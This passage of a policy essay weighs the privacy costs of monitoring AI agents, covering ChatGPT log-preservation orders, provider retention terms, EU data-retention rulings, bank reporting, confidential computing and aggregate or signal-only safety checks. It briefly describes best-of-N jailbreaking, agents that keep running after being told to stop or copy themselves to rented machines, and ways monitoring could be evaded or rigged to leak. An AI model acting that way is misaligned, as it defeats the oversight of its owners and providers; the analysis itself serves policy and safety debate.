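| Metadata: times and sizes of calls, accounts an agent contacts | No content, but habits and contacts | A record of someone's routine | The same record, with a name | Some; a source may avoid a journalist's agent |
| Content | Everything the agent reads and writes | Letters, medical questions, business plans | The same material, with a name | Probably the most |

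Chip readings fine enough to follow single tokens belong in the last row, because researchers have reconstructed text from them.

Content logs from agents reveal more than chat logs, which mostly contain what one user typed. An agent with access to an inbox copies other people's messages into its prompts. A month of the cake-box assistant's logs would include messages from bakers who never agreed to any provider's terms.

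The change in behavior is the hardest harm to measure. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney compared visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents on American mass surveillance. Visits fell by roughly 20 to 30 percent, depending on the comparison. Reading those articles was legal, so many of the people who stayed away probably gave up harmless reading.

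### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

A copyright case is the best evidence of what happens when a company has to keep content. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organizations later joined. They wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their articles. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". OpenAI (2025) objected that the order was unprecedented and threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users.

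OpenAI normally removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order suspended this for the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT. It also covered most users of OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. ChatGPT Enterprise and the version for universities were exempt, as were API customers with a zero-retention agreement, whose text OpenAI never stores. The order therefore left individuals who had deleted their chats with less privacy than organizations that had negotiated for it.

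The general duty to preserve logs, which covered nearly everyone, lasted four and a half months. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), which the parties had agreed to, ended it as of September 26. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It had to preserve new logs only for accounts linked to almost 90 web domains that the newspapers had listed, most of them apparently news sites.

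### Twenty million conversations

The newspapers also wanted to read older logs. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, they first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. By July 2025 they were asking for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with personal details removed. Anderson Kill, a law firm, notes that this sample left out temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats, and that it was unclear how well OpenAI had removed the details.

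In October OpenAI changed its offer, proposing to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the newspapers' work. Judge Wang refused and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99 percent of the chats had nothing to do with the case, which would mean that fewer than 2,000 of the 20 million were relevant.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that he found the smaller sample, the removal of personal details and a court order limiting how the parties could use the material to be sufficient safeguards. Even chats that reproduced none of the articles could help show whether OpenAI's use of them was fair. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about secret wiretaps, but Stein considered ChatGPT users' privacy interests weaker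 because they had given OpenAI their text voluntarily. That reasoning would apply to the owner of a business assistant but not to the baker whose email the assistant read.

Removing personal details without ruining the evidence also proved difficult. According to the newspapers' joint request for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026), OpenAI's first delivery contained 19 billion redactions. The judge put this at more than a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions in January. The newspapers also allege that OpenAI continued to delete logs while the preservation order was in force, including more than a million conversations chosen for the sample. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the allegations were "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*).

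In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). A law that required providers to keep agents' logs for safety reasons would create a similar store of records, and people in divorces, patent disputes and tax cases would soon ask for parts of it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

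OpenAI's and Anthropic's published terms show how much of this material exists. The table draws on the OpenAI page above, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and *Covered Models*.

| Product | Normal retention | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Until the user deletes a chat, then up to 30 days | Legal or security reasons |
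| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrators decide; up to 30 days after deletion | Legal duty |
| OpenAI API | 30 days for logs | Legal duty; features that store data for the customer |
| OpenAI API with zero retention | None | Images that may show child sexual abuse |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Until the user deletes a chat, then up to 30 days | Longer if the user allows training |
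| Anthropic API, most models | Up to 30 days | Legal duty; enforcement of its rules; zero-retention agreements |
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models | At least 30 days, then automatic deletion | Legal duty; safety investigations; temporary zero retention for some Fable customers |

The last row dates from June 2026, when Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* attributes the change to attacks that are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. A system that checks each request and then discards it could miss the pattern. Anthropic says no employee can read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in cases such as an automated flag, and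 a log they cannot alter records each time they do.

Cloud companies enforced the policy too. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, blocked requests to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unless the customer had turned on data sharing with the model's provider. Many companies in regulated industries found the models difficult to use on these terms. Until a new system is ready, Anthropic now lets eligible customers use its Fable models without data retention for their own internal applications.

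Zero retention only partly limits what a provider can learn about an agent. Because the scaffold resends the history with each request, the last request of the night can contain nearly everything the business assistant has done since evening. A provider that examined only that request could recognize an agent at work. It would have more trouble seeing that the assistant had also run on previous nights, which distinguishes it from a long job that ends.

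A retention period also does not determine who may read the text while it is stored. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action alleging that outside companies' staff review ChatGPT conversations without users' consent. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises business customers to ask about metadata and safety signals too, since a provider can keep these even if it promises to discard prompts.

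### Legal limits in Europe

Two principles in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) conflict with broad logging. Data minimization means an organization may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Storage limitation means it may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, makes a similar point about OpenAI, saying that a company that really cared about privacy would not have collected all the data in the first place.

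In the EU, a law can require companies to keep data only if it respects the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Court of Justice of the European Union has applied the Charter to telecom records, which show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said.

| Ruling | Data at issue | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Rights Ireland (2014) | Traffic and location data on almost everyone, for 6 to 24 months | The Court struck down the EU directive |
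| Tele2 Sverige and Watson (2016) | Similar data under national laws | No general retention to fight crime; targeted retention is possible for serious crime |
| La Quadrature du Net (2020) | Similar data, for national security | General retention is possible for a limited time against a genuine and serious threat, with independent review |
| SpaceNet (2022) | Traffic data for 10 weeks, location data for 4 | The shorter periods did not save the law |
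| La Quadrature du Net (2024) | Internet addresses linked to identities | General retention is possible even for ordinary offenses, under strict separation from other data |

These rulings concern telecom companies, so they do not directly decide what an AI provider must do. But the Court based them on the rights to private life and data protection, and its reasoning would be hard to avoid in a case about agent logs. A European law requiring 30 days of logs on every user would resemble the German law in the SpaceNet case, except that the logs would also contain content. In Schrems (2015), the Court said that giving authorities general access to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to private life, so no benefit can justify it.

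Supporters of logging would probably rely on the exception for national security. They would have to show that dangerous agents posed a genuine present or foreseeable threat, and a court or independent body would have to be able to review the order. A register of who rents chips is more likely to be upheld, since it is closer to the identity records in the 2024 ruling than to a log of what people wrote. Anthropic's own retention is a different matter because the company chose it. Under the GDPR, Anthropic has to show that keeping 30 days of text is necessary for its security purpose.

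Professional secrecy also limits monitoring. A law firm's agent may read a client's confession, and a hospital's agent may read a psychiatric file. In 2022 the Court of Justice partly struck down an EU duty to report tax arrangements because it made lawyers notify other advisers, which revealed that a client had consulted them. If the existence of such a relationship can deserve protection, metadata showing that a person's agent exchanged 40 messages with a criminal defense firm is sensitive too.

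Trade secrets have weaker protection against the state, and companies can also lose them through carelessness, because EU law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Each additional copy held by a provider or an authority gives a formula or a takeover plan another way to leak.

### What banks report, and what investigators use

Supporters of usage reporting can point out that society already accepts similar reporting by banks. American banks file a suspicious activity report when a transaction above a certain amount looks like a crime, and they are barred from telling the customer. In fiscal year 2023, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network received about 4.6 million of these reports and 20.8 million routine reports of large cash transactions.

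Official figures suggest that bank reports are useful to investigators, but they do not show how many individual reports matter. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, estimated that more than 72 percent of personnel at six law enforcement agencies had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. The tax authority's criminal investigators say that the main suspect appeared in such a report in about 87 percent of the cases they recommended for prosecution in fiscal years 2022 to 2024. Some of those reports may have gone unread until the case was under way, so the figure does not mean that reports started 87 percent of the cases.

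The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group that wants lighter rules, surveyed 19 banks and found that about 16 million automated alerts in 2017 led to 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4 percent of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. At those rates, 10,000 alerts would lead to 400 reports and about 16 inquiries. Investigators may use other reports without contacting the bank, so the number they use is probably higher.

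The comparison with banks supports reporting in narrow cases more than reporting on agents in general. Banks look for signs of money laundering, fraud and other crimes with long-established definitions, while "general agent" has no settled definition. A bank's report describes payments, whereas a report on the business assistant might quote letters from everyone it had written to. Banks must also keep a report and its supporting documents for five years, compared with Anthropic's 30-day retention period.

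### When the operator cannot read the prompts

All content monitoring assumes that the provider can read the content. Confidential computing, hardware protection that stops a machine's operator from reading the data on it, removes that assumption. It works in stages:

1. The chip starts a program in a protected area and encrypts data that leaves it.
2. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program.
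3. The user's device checks the signature and confirms that the program is the one the provider has promised to run.
4. The device encrypts the prompt with a key that only the protected program can use.
5. The model answers inside the protected area, and the program encrypts the answer for the user.

The operator can still see which account connected, when, and roughly how much data passed in each direction, but it cannot tell whether the text was a Portuguese contract or an instruction to find new customers. Hospitals and law firms want this confidentiality from the technology, and so does anyone running a prohibited agent.

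A legislature could let providers offer confidential computing only for bounded services, but providers would then have to know which customers were running agents, and they could not learn this from encrypted prompts. The legislature could instead restrict the tools available to protected programs. A program that has no internet access and cannot start itself can still translate contracts, but it is not much of an agent. This restriction would work for simple services but not for a hospital that wants an agent to arrange appointments.

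Confidential computing cannot fully hide an agent's actions from the people and services it deals with. When the cake-box assistant sends an email, the bakery can read it, and the email provider learns at least the address and the time. An authority should not rely on known hardware weaknesses to see the rest, since criminals could use the same weaknesses to read the hospital's files.

### Aggregate analysis

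Several methods are meant to help people learn about agents with less loss of privacy. One is to study large numbers of conversations without showing any of them to a person. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for doing this. A model reads each conversation and writes a short description without identifying details. Software then groups similar descriptions, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. The system discards groups with too few users, and another automated check looks for any remaining private details. Analysts see topics such as "help with job applications" and how common each one is. On about 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy.

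A version of Clio for agents could estimate how many agents look for customers, trade shares or start other agents, and whether those numbers are growing. It would be poor at finding a single prohibited agent. If only three owners in the country ran a certain kind of dangerous agent, the rule that removes small groups would leave them out of the results. Clio did help Anthropic find a network of accounts that produced spam for search engines, although no single conversation looked like a violation. But Anthropic could remove those accounts only because its staff could trace the pattern back to them, so the analysis was no longer purely aggregate.

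Simple counts can have a mathematical guarantee. Under a method called differential privacy, the provider adds a random number to each count before publishing it:

published count = true count + noise

If each owner adds at most one to the count, and the noise follows a suitable distribution with an average size of 1/ε, then adding or removing one owner changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, the average error is 10 agents and the factor is about 1.11, so readers can learn almost nothing about any one owner from the published number. An error of 10 is negligible in a count of 2 million agents that run overnight, but it makes a count of five agents that rent their own machines useless.

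### Checks that return only a signal

Another method runs the monitoring program where the content already is. In OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which the company previewed in August 2026, customers with zero retention keep their text on infrastructure they control. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. The customer sees the full alert and can share the text if it wants to appeal. The system is meant to detect, among other things, an agent that continues after being told to stop.

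Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, developed with more than 100 customers and due to reach them in phases from fall 2026. The text can stay in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's keys. Alerts go to the customer's staff, so the customer has to find people to handle the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

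Who receives the alert matters a great deal for agents. Anthropic's arrangement, which alerts only the customer, suits a bank that worries about a stolen password or an agent out of control. But if the customer owns a prohibited agent, the alert goes only to the person responsible for it. Under OpenAI's arrangement, the provider at least learns that something is happening and can act against the account.

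Confidential computing could make such a check more trustworthy. The attestation would cover the check as well as the model, so users could confirm exactly which program was examining their text and what it could send out. The size of the signal limits how much it can leak. With 10 categories and 4 levels of severity, there are 40 possible alerts, and each carries at most

log₂(40) ≈ 5.3 bits

Identifying one arbitrary token from the vocabulary in the earlier example takes up to 17.6 bits. Even a check rigged to leak text through an alert every night for a month could pass on only about nine such tokens. The alert's category can still do harm, since an innocent vaccine researcher may lose an account over an alert marked "biological weapons".

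A check in the protected area could read tool calls, count the days since a person last responded, and detect when an agent starts copies of itself. Like a human reviewer, it would have trouble determining whether a goal is open-ended. Nobody outside that area could resolve a false alarm without asking the customer for the text. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machine would not install the check.

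### Short retention with warrants

An authority can also leave the logs with the provider and read them only when it has a reason. The provider still deletes text after 30 days. When the bakery complains about 4,000 emails in one night, an investigator asks the provider to preserve the records of the account that sent them. American law already allows such requests and requires the provider to keep the records for 90 days, renewable once. The investigator takes the evidence to a judge and reads the text only if the judge issues a warrant.

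Freezing a provider's existing logs after a complaint or some other lead reduces most users' privacy no further than current retention does, and it gives the investigator the full text in the cases that matter. Thirty days of logs would show that the business assistant had worked every night without its owner. But because the method depends on a lead, it would not find an agent that had quietly copied itself to rented machines. If the complaint came after six weeks, the first messages would be gone. With zero retention there would be no logs to freeze, though the investigator could ask the provider to start recording new requests.

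Telemetry that excludes content intrudes on privacy less than the other methods, but no published test shows that it can distinguish an agent from a service.

### Whether the danger justifies broad logging

The case for broad logging begins with the size of the possible harm. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a technology that would let a few people destroy a civilization. Bostrom argues that if it existed, states would need to prevent nearly every attempt to use it that way, which could require watching almost everyone almost all the time. The argument is conditional, and Bostrom acknowledges that such surveillance could help a tyrant. Someone who believes that a general agent could be that technology will consider a month of stored prompts a minor loss of privacy.

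Anthropic and OpenAI argue more modestly that providers need to compare requests over time. This is persuasive for attacks made up of many harmless-looking steps, and Anthropic's reports of espionage and extortion show that such attacks happen. The argument supports storing text for a limited time and letting software compare it, but it does not by itself support giving an authority access.

Opponents reply that a system for watching everyone rarely stays limited to its original purpose. *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021) makes this argument about proposals to scan people's phones for illegal images. Whoever controls the list of forbidden material can extend it, and users can't easily tell when that has happened. A check for open-ended agents could likewise become a check for agents that help organize a strike. Publishing the program and every change to it would make this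 harder to hide, but a government with the power to require the check could still expand it.

Monitoring must also be likely to work, since even a very large danger does not justify a measure that does little to reduce it. Bostrom's argument depends on monitoring that catches nearly everyone, but logging by model providers would miss owners who moved their agents to private machines.

The objection is weaker for the most capable models that nobody can download. Someone who needs Fable 5.2 for an attack cannot run a copy elsewhere, so 30 days of retention covers the intended people. Customers who dislike the terms can use another model. For agents in general, the evidence favors published counts, checks that return a small signal, and warrants for individual accounts. A government that wanted more monitoring would need to show that dangerous agents were running on hosted models and that these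 measures had failed to find them.
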